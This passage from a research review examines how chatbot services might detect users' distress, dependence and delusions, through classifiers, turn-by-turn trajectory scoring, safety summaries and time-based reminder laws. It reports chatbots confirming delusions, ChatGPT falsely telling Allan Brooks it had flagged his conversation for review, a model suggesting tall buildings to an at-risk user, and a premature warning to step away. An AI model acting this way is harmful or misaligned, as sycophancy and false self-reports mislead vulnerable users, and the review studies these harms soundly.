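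Intimacy can also make a conversation longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, which gives the user a reason to stay. The randomised trial by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence for this direction, because the chatbot's manner came before the longer conversations. Their results work out to about 15% more messages per session with the warm chatbot than with the neutral one.

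The biggest gap is that the study has no comparison group. All 19 people reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell how often a conversation of 1,000 messages goes wrong. Ana's novel might take as many messages as the chats of one participant who began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters, and length alone wouldn't distinguish the two. Half of the conversations in these logs had 14 messages or fewer, so even people who came to serious harm had many short chats.

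Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these cases and can't be used to identify delusional conversations in general, and that their results are correlations. An experiment could test drift directly by restarting a random subset of long conversations and comparing the next replies with those in the rest.

### Turns and tokens instead of minutes

If drift comes from accumulated text, a service should count the turns or, better, the tokens in a single context. Tokens are more precise because one pasted document can add as much text as a hundred short messages.

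Ana and Ben show how far a token count can differ from minutes or days of use. Suppose their messages are as long as the average turn in Lee's conversation, about 260 tokens. If Ana starts a new chat each Saturday, she accumulates roughly 15,500 tokens in three hours. If Ben makes all his five-minute visits in one thread, he passes 30,000 tokens on the second day. Ben's sessions are shorter, but his chatbot has more accumulated text to work from.

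Even a limit set in tokens can't work for every model, since the same 30,000 tokens made some models worse and others more careful. Each company would have to test its own models at different lengths to find out where, if anywhere, they begin to fail.

The simplest remedy, Microsoft's, is to clear the context and let the user carry on. But this also removes warning signs. If someone talks about wanting to die and then asks for a list of tall bridges in a new chat, the request looks harmless. Restarting the safer models that Nicholls and colleagues tested would discard the material that prompted them to intervene. OpenAI addresses this by carrying over safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that the company keeps for a limited time.

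Users can also undo the effect of starting a new conversation. One participant in the study of chat logs asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another. Memory features could have a similar effect without any effort from the user.

It may be better to correct the model during the conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) added a separate safety layer to two models in simulated mental health conversations. The share of responses that psychologists judged to have the right urgency for the emerging risk rose from 28.3% to 87.5%. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the chatbot's replies take account of a running score for delusional language in the user's messages. This substantially weakened the escalation.

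Unlike a pause alone, all of these remedies change the model's input or how it replies. None of them requires the user to leave.

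## Which signs of distress and dependence can be read in messages?

Researchers and companies use classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, to look for signs of distress and dependence because people can't read millions of conversations a day. In recent studies, the classifier is usually a language model that follows written instructions. These classifiers find many of the signs that human readers find, but a sign in a message can be weak evidence that its writer is distressed or dependent.

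### How a language model labels a message

A service that wants to find messages in which someone relies on a chatbot for comfort first needs a written definition that separates this from similar behaviour, such as thanking the chatbot for a useful answer. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of companion chatbot users, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their models a definition of one behaviour at a time, an explanation of how it differed from related behaviours, and decision rules. In some tests they added seven labelled examples, two that showed the behaviour and five that didn't.

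The model then classified the message as a yes or no, using up to five messages on either side as context. Context matters because "I can't manage without you" may be a sign of dependence if the user is addressing the chatbot, but not if the user is drafting a card for a colleague who is leaving. A service that responds immediately can't use later messages, so a live classifier might do worse than the ones in the study.

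A service can also collect several ratings and choose how many must agree before it acts. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) looked for signs of a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot by combining five ratings at three levels of strictness. It used only 30 dialogues, all written by Anthropic's Claude, so its results may not apply to real users.

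The cutoff can matter more than the quality of each rating. Suppose each rating is "yes" for 80% of messages that show dependence and 10% of those that don't, and that errors are independent across the five ratings.

| Ratings needed to flag a message | Dependent messages flagged | Other messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| At least three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
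| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

In practice, one model tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking it five times helps less than the table suggests.

Researchers then compare the software's labels with those of human coders. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the messages the coders flagged that the software also flags. Precision is the share of the software's flags that the coders agree with, which is the positive predictive value if we treat the coders as correct. The F1 score combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high.

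### Signs of distress

Affect markers are signs in a message of the writer's emotional state, such as hopelessness, agitation or loneliness. They can appear in the first message, so they could identify someone in crisis who sends only four. Phang and colleagues built emotion classifiers for the OpenAI and MIT studies. A positive loneliness label from one of these classifiers means that the text fits a description of loneliness, but it doesn't measure how lonely the writer is.

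People agree fairly well about emotions in text when they can see the surrounding conversation. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.81 for sadness and 0.84 for distress connected with the chatbot, although the coders confirmed only seven examples of the first and nine of the second. It was 0.58 for hurt or anger after a conflict with the chatbot. Software also detected this hurt or anger less accurately (an F1 of 0.78 at best) than emotions that the chatbot's own words had provoked (0.91).

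In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for distress on a much larger scale, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. After a quick screening step, a Claude model rated the user's vulnerability as none, mild, moderate or severe. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, meaning an acute crisis or an imminent danger.

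To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, including vulnerability. The model chose the same level as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easier on a four-level scale, where a program that always answered "mild" would do so in every case except the severe ones.

A reader can understand a message's words and still misjudge the person who wrote it. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues asked a chatbot whether he should just carry on living as he had been. On its own, the question could sound like despair, but he was asking whether to keep pursuing a girl he liked. "I want it all to end" might come from someone planning suicide, someone quoting a song, or someone frustrated with a kitchen renovation. Conversely, a person who has already decided to die may write calmly about ordinary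 things such as train times.

### Fourteen signs of overreliance

Signs of dependence reflect how someone relates to the chatbot, and a person can show them without being upset. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which they don't consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy.

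The researchers drew on 44 earlier publications to list 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance. They then studied conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion service, had donated for research. They removed 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play, which left 114 from 110 English-speaking adults. Three to five coders read each transcript and kept the labels most of them agreed on.

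The messages in the table below are invented examples. The last column gives the F1 score of the best classifier the researchers tried for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What a user might write | Transcripts with it, of 114 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a real companion | "You're a proper friend to me." | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing private life | "Dad moved out and I can't sleep." | 35 | 0.85 |
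| Trusting its personal advice | "You're usually right. Should I leave him?" | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | "Talk to me until I calm down." | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge feelings or big decisions | "Tell me whether I'm right to be angry." | 13 | 0.93 |
| Catching its emotions | "Now you've made me nervous too." | 9 | 0.91 |
| Distress when it breaks character | "Stop sounding like a help desk." | 8 | 0.77 |
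| Hurt after a conflict with it | "That was cruel. I thought you cared." | 6 | 0.78 |
| Claiming that it is uniquely understanding | "Nobody else gets me like you do." | 5 | 0.96 |
| No longer needing other people | "I've stopped ringing my friends." | 5 | 0 |
| Using it to fill a gap in human company | "The flat feels less empty with you here." | 4 | 1.00 |
| Making it part of one's identity | "I became myself by talking to you." | 3 | 0.91 |
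| Fear of losing it | "I'm scared the update will erase you." | 2 | 0.96 |
| Returning despite trying to stop | "I deleted the app again, and here I am." | 1 | 0 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Transcripts with any of them typically had four such messages, but five transcripts contained 61% of the labelled messages.

The coders separately looked for relational harm, meaning a bad outcome from the conversation or the relationship with the chatbot. Using 35 categories, including anger, loss of autonomy and isolation, they found harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The harms ranged widely in seriousness. One user argued with a chatbot that had a different sense of humour. Another told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. A third wrote that she didn't want to keep living as she was,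 after her chatbot recommended a therapist she couldn't afford.

A user's sadness about a parent's illness wouldn't count as relational harm if the user only told the chatbot about it. This exclusion makes sense for studying how chatbots affect people, but a service trying to find people who are already struggling would need to look for that sadness too. The 10.5% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many of these users were unwell.

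### How reliable are the classifiers?

Nguyen and colleagues tested three open-source models (Gemma, Kimi and GLM). They counted a classifier as satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for messages with the behaviour, and if the average of that F1 and its F1 for messages without the behaviour was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory classifier.

These scores are probably too high. The researchers tried up to 24 combinations of model and instructions for each behaviour, and the best result from many attempts on the same data partly reflects luck. Luck matters most for the rarest behaviours, such as filling a gap in human company, where the perfect score is based on at most seven messages from four transcripts.

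The behaviours were also much more common in the test than in real conversations. One test message in five showed the behaviour being tested, so that scores for different behaviours could be compared. In the full set of transcripts, about one user message in 71 showed dependence on the chatbot for comfort. In the test, one of the best classifiers for this behaviour caught 78% of the messages that showed it, and 79% of its flags were correct. If it wrongly flagged messages without the behaviour at the same rate in ordinary use, only about 18% of its flags would be correct.

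The true figure may be better, because half of the negative messages in the test were deliberately difficult ones that showed some other sign of overreliance. But even if all the false alarms came from those messages, about 44% of the classifier's flags in ordinary use would still be wrong.

No classifier found any examples of the two remaining behaviours, no longer needing other people and returning despite trying to stop. These were the rarest, with five examples and one respectively. They are also among the behaviours closest to problematic use, so the classifiers did worst on behaviours a service might most need to detect. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that records of use over time, along with users' own reports, may capture compulsive use better than text does. Ben, who opens his chatbot eight times a day, might never write that he has tried to stop, but the service's records would clearly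 show his pattern of visits.

### Why wait for a pattern?

Nguyen and colleagues want services to respond to recurring and combined signs rather than single ones, partly because the signs are much more common than harm. A service that acted on any sign would have responded to 72 of these transcripts, at most 12 of which contained observable harm. Treating the chatbot as a companion was the most widespread sign. It was also the hardest of the 12 detectable behaviours to classify, because affection towards a chatbot can look like ordinary friendliness.

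The other reason is that the same behaviour can mean different things depending on what accompanies it. One participant told a chatbot about problems with her boyfriend, which many people do without harm. But she also wrote that she had nobody else to turn to and would hold the chatbot responsible if the relationship ended badly. Together, these messages suggest that she had little other support and was handing an important decision to the chatbot.

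This reading of the cases is sensible but untested. The researchers looked closely at the 12 transcripts with harm and described which behaviours appeared alongside it, but they didn't test whether a combination of signs predicts later harm better than one sign does. They also say their data can't show whether the behaviours or the harm came first. Some of the overlap between signs and harm comes from the definitions, as it does in questionnaires about compulsive use, because "dependency" and "attachment" are themselves categories of harm and account for about a fifth of the harm the coders found.

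If a service acts after a fixed number of signs, such as ten, it will mostly flag people who write a lot. Counting signs per hundred messages would reduce this bias, though the rate would be unreliable in short conversations. A service should respond to a single clear statement of suicidal intent without waiting for a pattern.

### Rating dependence across a whole conversation

Sharma and colleagues rated whole conversations instead of single messages. Their rubric for reliance and dependency is mainly about how well a person can function without the chatbot:

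- **None:** the chatbot is one resource among many, and the user functions normally without it.
- **Mild:** the user checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it, but still manages.
- **Moderate:** the user has difficulty functioning without it, is distressed when it is unavailable, and takes many problems to it.
- **Severe:** the user can't get through the day without it.

None of these levels requires a minimum number of hours or messages. Ana could spend three hours on her novel every Saturday and still be rated "none" if she would happily write without the chatbot. Ben's habitual checking sounds at least mild, but the researchers rated each conversation separately and couldn't follow people from one to the next. If each of his visits is a new conversation, the habit might not show in any of them.

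The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about one in 390 of the full sample. Nearly all descriptions of these conversations mentioned intensive use for support, and compulsive use was also common. In one severe group, people asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first and worried about reaching their message limits. About a quarter of the users had no working support from other people, but most had some.

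Conversations in that severe group ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, so a limit on turns would have reached many of these users. But the researchers don't report how many equally long conversations showed no dependence, so these figures don't establish length as a reliable sign. Severe signs also appeared in short conversations. In one group, people treated the chatbot as a master whose permission they needed, and some of those conversations had only about six exchanges.

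Conversations rated higher for reliance also showed more signs that they could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. This supports using reliance as a warning sign, but the same model rated both from the same text. The definitions also overlap, since someone who asks the chatbot what to do all day could score highly for both reliance and handing over decisions.

The model's reliance ratings were among those that most often matched a human rater's. But the check covered only 50 English conversations, chosen to include many severe cases, and used only one rater. In a separate test, the screening step also missed about 9% of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, vulnerability or similar risk factors, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

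### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts, which contain over a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT also persuaded Brooks that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die.

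The time Brooks spent talking to ChatGPT was a strong warning sign by itself, though it couldn't have shown what was wrong. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that he spent 300 hours in the conversation over around three weeks, or about 14 hours a day. A reminder set at two or three hours would have reached him repeatedly. Few people talk to a chatbot that much for any reason, so use this extreme would justify a closer look, even though three hours on a Saturday does not.

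The text of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT could have revealed warning signs. Adler ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released publicly. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and that more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

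These labels describe the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's state of mind, so a company can correct an excessively agreeable model without deciding whether the user is ill. But the percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison to ordinary conversations. If ChatGPT agreed almost as consistently with people planning holidays, the classifiers would have flagged those conversations too, and a high score would reflect the model's general behaviour more than anything particular to Brooks.

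Nobody seems to have acted on either warning during the episode. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used these classifiers on live conversations. Brooks eventually stopped believing the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

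He then tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but it couldn't do that. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A second gave general advice about AI errors, and a third round of messages also failed to address the details. The worst was over by then, so better replies wouldn't have prevented the delusion, but they might have helped OpenAI find other users in the same position.

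OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is suing OpenAI.

### What the labels can miss

Role-play can cause false alarms. If a novelist asks a chatbot to play her heroine and writes the lover's farewell letter herself, a classifier may flag the letter as a sign of her own despair. Nguyen and colleagues removed pure role-play by hand, which a service with millions of users can't do. When Sharma and colleagues looked for people who treated the chatbot as an authority, the second most common group they flagged was users who did the opposite and made the chatbot call them "Master." But a service can't safely ignore everything that looks like fiction, because some users insist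 that a romance with a chatbot is real.

A classifier can miss distress or dependence in users who say little, because it can only label what they type. Among participants whose data included usable timestamps, half donated histories that covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show whether a behaviour recurs. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

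Labels may not transfer between languages and cultures. Sharma and colleagues list "Sensei" among the titles people use when they treat a chatbot as a mentor, but in Japanese it is an ordinary way to address a teacher. A classifier might label politeness as deference, or miss distress that people in some cultures express as headaches and tiredness. Both studies checked their labels only in English.

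Outsiders also have trouble checking companies' labels. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for publishing estimates of how often problematic exchanges occur without describing in detail how it identified them. OpenAI warned that its future figures might not be comparable, which would make it hard to tell whether the problem was shrinking.

The most serious gap is that researchers have checked these labels against other readers' judgments, not against measures of users' health. Five coders can agree that a message shows dependence even if the person who wrote it is well. To find out whether the labels identify people at risk, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare the labels with later questionnaires, diagnoses or treatment records. The people who donated their conversations to Nguyen and colleagues' dataset had already answered survey questions about their attachment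 to the chatbot, so a first step would be to check whether the labels match those answers.

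## Does the direction of a conversation reveal risk sooner?

A label on a single message can't show whether the person who wrote it is getting worse. If someone writes "I think the signals are meant for me," it matters whether a week ago they would have dismissed the idea or were already certain of it. A conversation's content trajectory is how features such as the user's certainty change from turn to turn or session to session. A monitor that tracked it might detect a slow deterioration before any single message looked alarming and before the conversation became long. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but mostly on chatbots talking to simulated users.

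### The case for judging the whole conversation

Morrin argues that most safety tests can miss harms that build up slowly because they grade only a chatbot's final reply, often after five turns or fewer. Morrin compares these tests to alcohol programmes aimed only at people who already have jaundice.

Morrin wants researchers to score every turn and report when signs of risk first appear, how they build, and whether the chatbot keeps trying to help. Some of the methods already exist in other fields. Psychotherapy researchers track sudden changes within or between sessions and whether patient and therapist repair a disagreement. Researchers could use time-to-event analysis to estimate how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk sign, so a company could check whether a change to its chatbot delays that sign.

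But text alone isn't enough, in Morrin's view, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Researchers should therefore also ask people, after a short conversation:

- how certain they are of what they believe
- whether they would consider evidence against it
- how agitated or energised they feel (their arousal)
- how strongly they want to carry on talking

They should then find out how those people slept that night and what they did afterwards. Two men could have nearly identical transcripts in which each tells a chatbot that a neighbour is signalling to him. One would drop the idea if the neighbour explained the flashing lights, and he goes to bed. The other thinks any explanation would be part of the plot, and he stays up until five.

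Answers to these questions could warn of trouble earlier than hours of use, since certainty can rise within ten minutes. But a service would have to ask its users the questions, which Morrin proposes mainly for research.

### How to compute a trajectory

The first step is to score each of the user's messages. Suppose software rates each one from 0 to 10 for how firmly it expresses a false belief, and Carla and David each send ten messages about a neighbour's lights.

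| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| David | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

The conversations have the same length and the same average score, but Carla is becoming convinced while David is changing his mind. Three measures describe the difference:

- **Slope** is the change per turn along the straight line that best fits the scores. It is +0.89 for Carla and −0.89 for David.
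- **First crossing** is the first turn at which the score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 6, Carla crosses at turn 7 and David at turn 1.
- **Persistence** is how long the score stays at or above the threshold. Both spend four turns in a row there, but Carla is still there when the conversation ends.

A rule based only on when a score first crosses the threshold would flag David, who is recovering, six turns before Carla. A rule that required a rise of three points within five turns would never flag David, and it would flag Carla at turn 5, when her score was only 4. But it would also produce more false alarms, because a harmless conversation with scores that varied between 1 and 4 could trigger it. Waiting for three turns in a row at 6 or above would prevent that false alarm but delay Carla's flag until turn 9. Her last message alone would also reveal the problem, but only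 once her score had reached 8.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* applied similar measures to the chatbot's side of a conversation. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who slides from stress into psychosis. Four raters scored how clearly each reply recognised a mental health problem. GPT-5.1 Instant first described the problem in clinical terms on day 7 but did so consistently only from day 21. Claude Opus 3 first did so on day 26 and never did so consistently. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves because a straight line would describe such a change badly.

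### Three tests that score every turn

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted 12-turn conversations, each divided into four phases of three turns. The user first mentions loneliness, curiosity or anxiety, then starts to see hidden patterns, then becomes convinced and withdraws from other people, and finally plans to act. Another model scores the chatbot's replies for confirming the delusion (0 to 2), enabling harm (0 to 2) and suggesting that the user seek help (yes or no).

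The researchers tested eight models across a total of 1,536 turns. The average score for confirming delusions was 0.91, where 1 means continuing the conversation without challenging or endorsing the belief. The models suggested outside help in 37% of the turns in which the researchers looked for it, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 began suggesting help early and continued to do so, averaging 4.56 suggestions out of a possible six. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.69 and rarely suggested help even in the last turn.

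In half of the scripts, the user hides the delusion and the plan behind innocent-sounding requests. The models suggested help about half as often in these conversations (1.55 times per conversation, compared with 2.89 in the other scripts). In one, a user who believes the world is sending him messages says he needs "a much higher perspective" and asks for London's tallest buildings with public access. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended several. The question is harmless by itself, so a monitor would have to connect it with the earlier turns to detect the risk.

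The scripts in psychosis-bench are fixed, so the user gets worse at the same pace whatever the chatbot replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead had a model play the user and adapt to the replies. Their test, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, with six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. Another model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

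Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, particularly with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some of the rise may come from the design, since the simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure and could stop after getting one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four patterns in the conversations' scores. Some stayed low, some rose gradually, some rose early and stayed high, and some rose and then recovered. Slope could give an early warning when scores rose gradually, but scores that rose early and stayed high began rising right after the first turn, before a monitor would have enough of them to estimate a slope.

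Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the unaltered version, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. The improvement is small on a ten-point scale, but it is causal evidence that correcting a chatbot's first high-scoring reply affects its later replies.

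*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. It based 30 invented users on features of 40 reported cases, and ran each user both with a delusion and with similar distress but no delusion. When asked to rate the user's distress, the models recognised it about equally well in both versions, but some then failed to act on it when the user was deluded. In the last four turns, when users talked about harming themselves or others, the small open model OLMo-3-7B suggested help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this problem, and they confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns.

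Aquilina and colleagues varied how quickly distress rose before those last four turns, and the pace made no difference to the average outcome. But in conversations with a delusion, chatbots that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). A long run of unchallenged agreement may therefore be a better warning sign than a rapid rise in distress, although the correlation could also arise because weaker models both agree more and help less.

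All three tests evaluate how chatbots behave with simulated users, so they don't show that a monitor can predict harm in people. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they designed SIM-VAIL to compare models, not to predict any individual's risk. The scores are also noisy. SIM-VAIL's automated ratings correlated with clinicians' ratings at only 0.49, although that was higher than the correlation between clinicians (0.41).

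### Do monitors notice risk earlier than people do?

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, a study by the company Sword Health, offers the most direct evidence on timing. Its monitor checks each new message, together with the conversation so far, for a risk of self-harm or harm to others. Psychologists read the same simulated conversations and marked where they first saw a risk that called for action.

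Reading the whole conversation rarely let the monitor flag risk before the psychologists did. In 264 unsafe conversations, the monitor first flagged the same turn as the psychologists in 55.3% of cases, an earlier turn in 1.9%, and a later turn in about 35%. It missed the rest. The standard was demanding because a turn counted as risky if even one psychologist marked it. It is also hard to test whether a monitor detects risk sooner if experts can't agree on when the risk began. When more than one psychologist saw a risk in a conversation, they chose the same starting turn 61.3% of the time and were more than one turn apart 25.4% of the time.

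Other researchers have looked for slower changes. *AI Psychosis* scored users' messages for their resemblance to posts in online forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. Scores rose over 34 turns for simulated users based on frequent posters in those forums, but stayed level or fell for those based on people who posted about subjects such as cooking. The direction of the scores separated the two groups, but the researchers had chosen the groups for the same kind of language they were scoring.

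In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied persistence in real conversations from people who reported harm. Their software, developed at Microsoft, checks a chatbot's replies for eight risky behaviours. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to do the same. After a reply that claimed to have emotions, the next was 3.6 times as likely as average to do so. These behaviours come in runs, which is useful for a monitor that relies on persistence. But because the average covers all conversations, these ratios would also be high if some conversations were full of such replies from start to finish. Akpinar and colleagues haven't tested whether the runs predict harm.

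### Safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, temporary notes, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation to refuse to give details, calm the situation or suggest help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long to keep considering it.

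The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. It distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory. In its tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

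OpenAI again gives no starting rates for these internal tests. If half of responses were safe before, a 39% improvement could mean a rise to about 70%, or to 89% if the company means percentage points. OpenAI also doesn't report how often a note made ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone who wasn't at risk.

A safety summary records that a danger appeared, which is simpler than measuring whether someone is getting worse. It suits a crisis that a person has already mentioned. The announced scope does not include delusions and dependence, which develop more slowly and for which the direction of a conversation should matter most.

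### Can a 12-turn test represent months of use?

The people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had much longer histories than any simulated user. Some exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots, in hundreds of conversations over a few months. The simulated user in psychosis-bench goes from vague loneliness to a dangerous plan in 12 turns.

Short tests can therefore make the slope look easier to detect than it is. Carla's score rises by seven points in ten turns. If the same rise took 900 turns, it would average less than 0.01 points per turn, and ordinary variation between messages would hide it. A monitor would have to compare averages over days or weeks, and a company could learn little about where to set the threshold for those averages from one that worked in a 12-turn test.

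Short tests may also make chatbots look safer than they are in long use. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the short histories in DelusionEval, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Morrin suggests checking short tests against occasional much longer ones and against full transcripts from real users.

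### Therapy, grief and fiction

Some conversations get darker for good reasons. A widow might begin by asking about pension forms and, ten messages later, write about how much she misses her husband. Her distress score would rise steeply because she had started to talk about her grief, not because the conversation was harming her. Someone working through a painful memory could show the same rise.

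It might help to score certainty and openness to contrary evidence as well as distress. The widow, for example, grows sadder without becoming more fixed in her beliefs. This would help less with fiction, because the heroine of Ana's novel might become more certain in every chapter that her husband is a spy.

Software already confuses some of these cases. When Aquilina and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to assess users for delusions, it wrongly identified delusions in 62% of the turns that contained only distress. Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to check conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, and it flagged more than a quarter of the chatbot's replies for claiming to have a body. About 77% of the flagged replies described actions between asterisks, a common convention in role-play. The researchers couldn't say how many of the flags were mistakes.

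A second check can remove some errors. In the Sword Health system, a slower model reviews each flagged message for metaphor, exaggeration and descriptions of past events. Even so, the system flagged about 15% of the safe conversations in its test.

Reacting too early can also do harm. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the user to step away from the chatbot on day 3, when he had described only stress, a bad night's sleep and worries about being watched through his devices. The researchers consider this premature because people with early and uncertain symptoms may need reassurance and help testing their fears against reality before they will accept treatment.

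### Keeping the data

To follow a person across sessions, a service has to link those sessions and keep some information from each. It could detect a direction in Ben's five-minute visits only if it could compare this week's with last month's. Longer records are harder to make anonymous. Moore and colleagues didn't release their longer test conversations because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details from them.

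A service could keep one score per session and delete the text. A leak would expose less, but nobody could check whether a high score came from a passage of fiction. A rising score for suicide risk would still be very sensitive, even without the messages behind it.

Akpinar and colleagues score only the chatbot's replies, partly to protect privacy. They recommend encrypting the results, restricting access to them and deleting them when they are no longer needed, and they warn against using them to judge particular users or conversations. A company could follow that advice while using the results to improve its model, but not while using them to decide when to interrupt someone, because that requires judging a particular user or conversation.

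Morrin calls for informed consent, anonymised data and strict limits on access when research links transcripts to health records. A chatbot company could ask users for similar consent to track them long-term, but people who are starting to believe that someone is watching them may be among the least likely to agree.

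## Do reminders and limits based on time help?

A timer avoids these privacy problems because it doesn't need a record of what users write. A service only has to show a notice after a set time, and several governments now require one. Nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether these notices help chatbot users. The closest evidence comes from gambling, video games and phones, where reminders have changed the behavior of a small share of people.

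### What the laws require

Laws on companion chatbots use two kinds of notice. An AI notice tells users that they aren't talking to a person, while a break reminder suggests that they stop for a while. Both often run on the same three-hour timer, so summaries tend to treat them as one. The table lists them separately. It draws on Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* for the provisions in California, Oregon and Washington, and on the laws of New York and China.

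| Law | In force | AI notice | Notice about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users, at the start and every three hours | None |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person; known minors every three hours | Known minors, every three hours: take a break |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, plus a pop-up for those who show signs of dependence | All users, every two hours: watch the time |
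| Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person; known or likely minors every three hours | Known or likely minors, every three hours: take a break |
| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users, at the start and every three hours; minors every hour | None |

Washington's law requires the most frequent notice in the table, hourly for minors, but the notice only tells them that the chatbot isn't human. *The Rest of the West* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the law also restricts chatbots from discouraging minors who want a break. The law doesn't require anyone to suggest one.

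None of these four American laws requires a break reminder for adults. A 40-year-old in California could talk to a companion chatbot for ten hours without seeing any notice, as long as the chatbot was obviously software.

Other states passed similar laws in 2026. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users. Idaho and Nebraska require them every three hours for minors only, and Connecticut requires them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. MultiState describes all of these as notices that the chatbot is an AI. Its list doesn't show which of these states also require break reminders, because it groups California and Oregon, which do, with Idaho and Nebraska.

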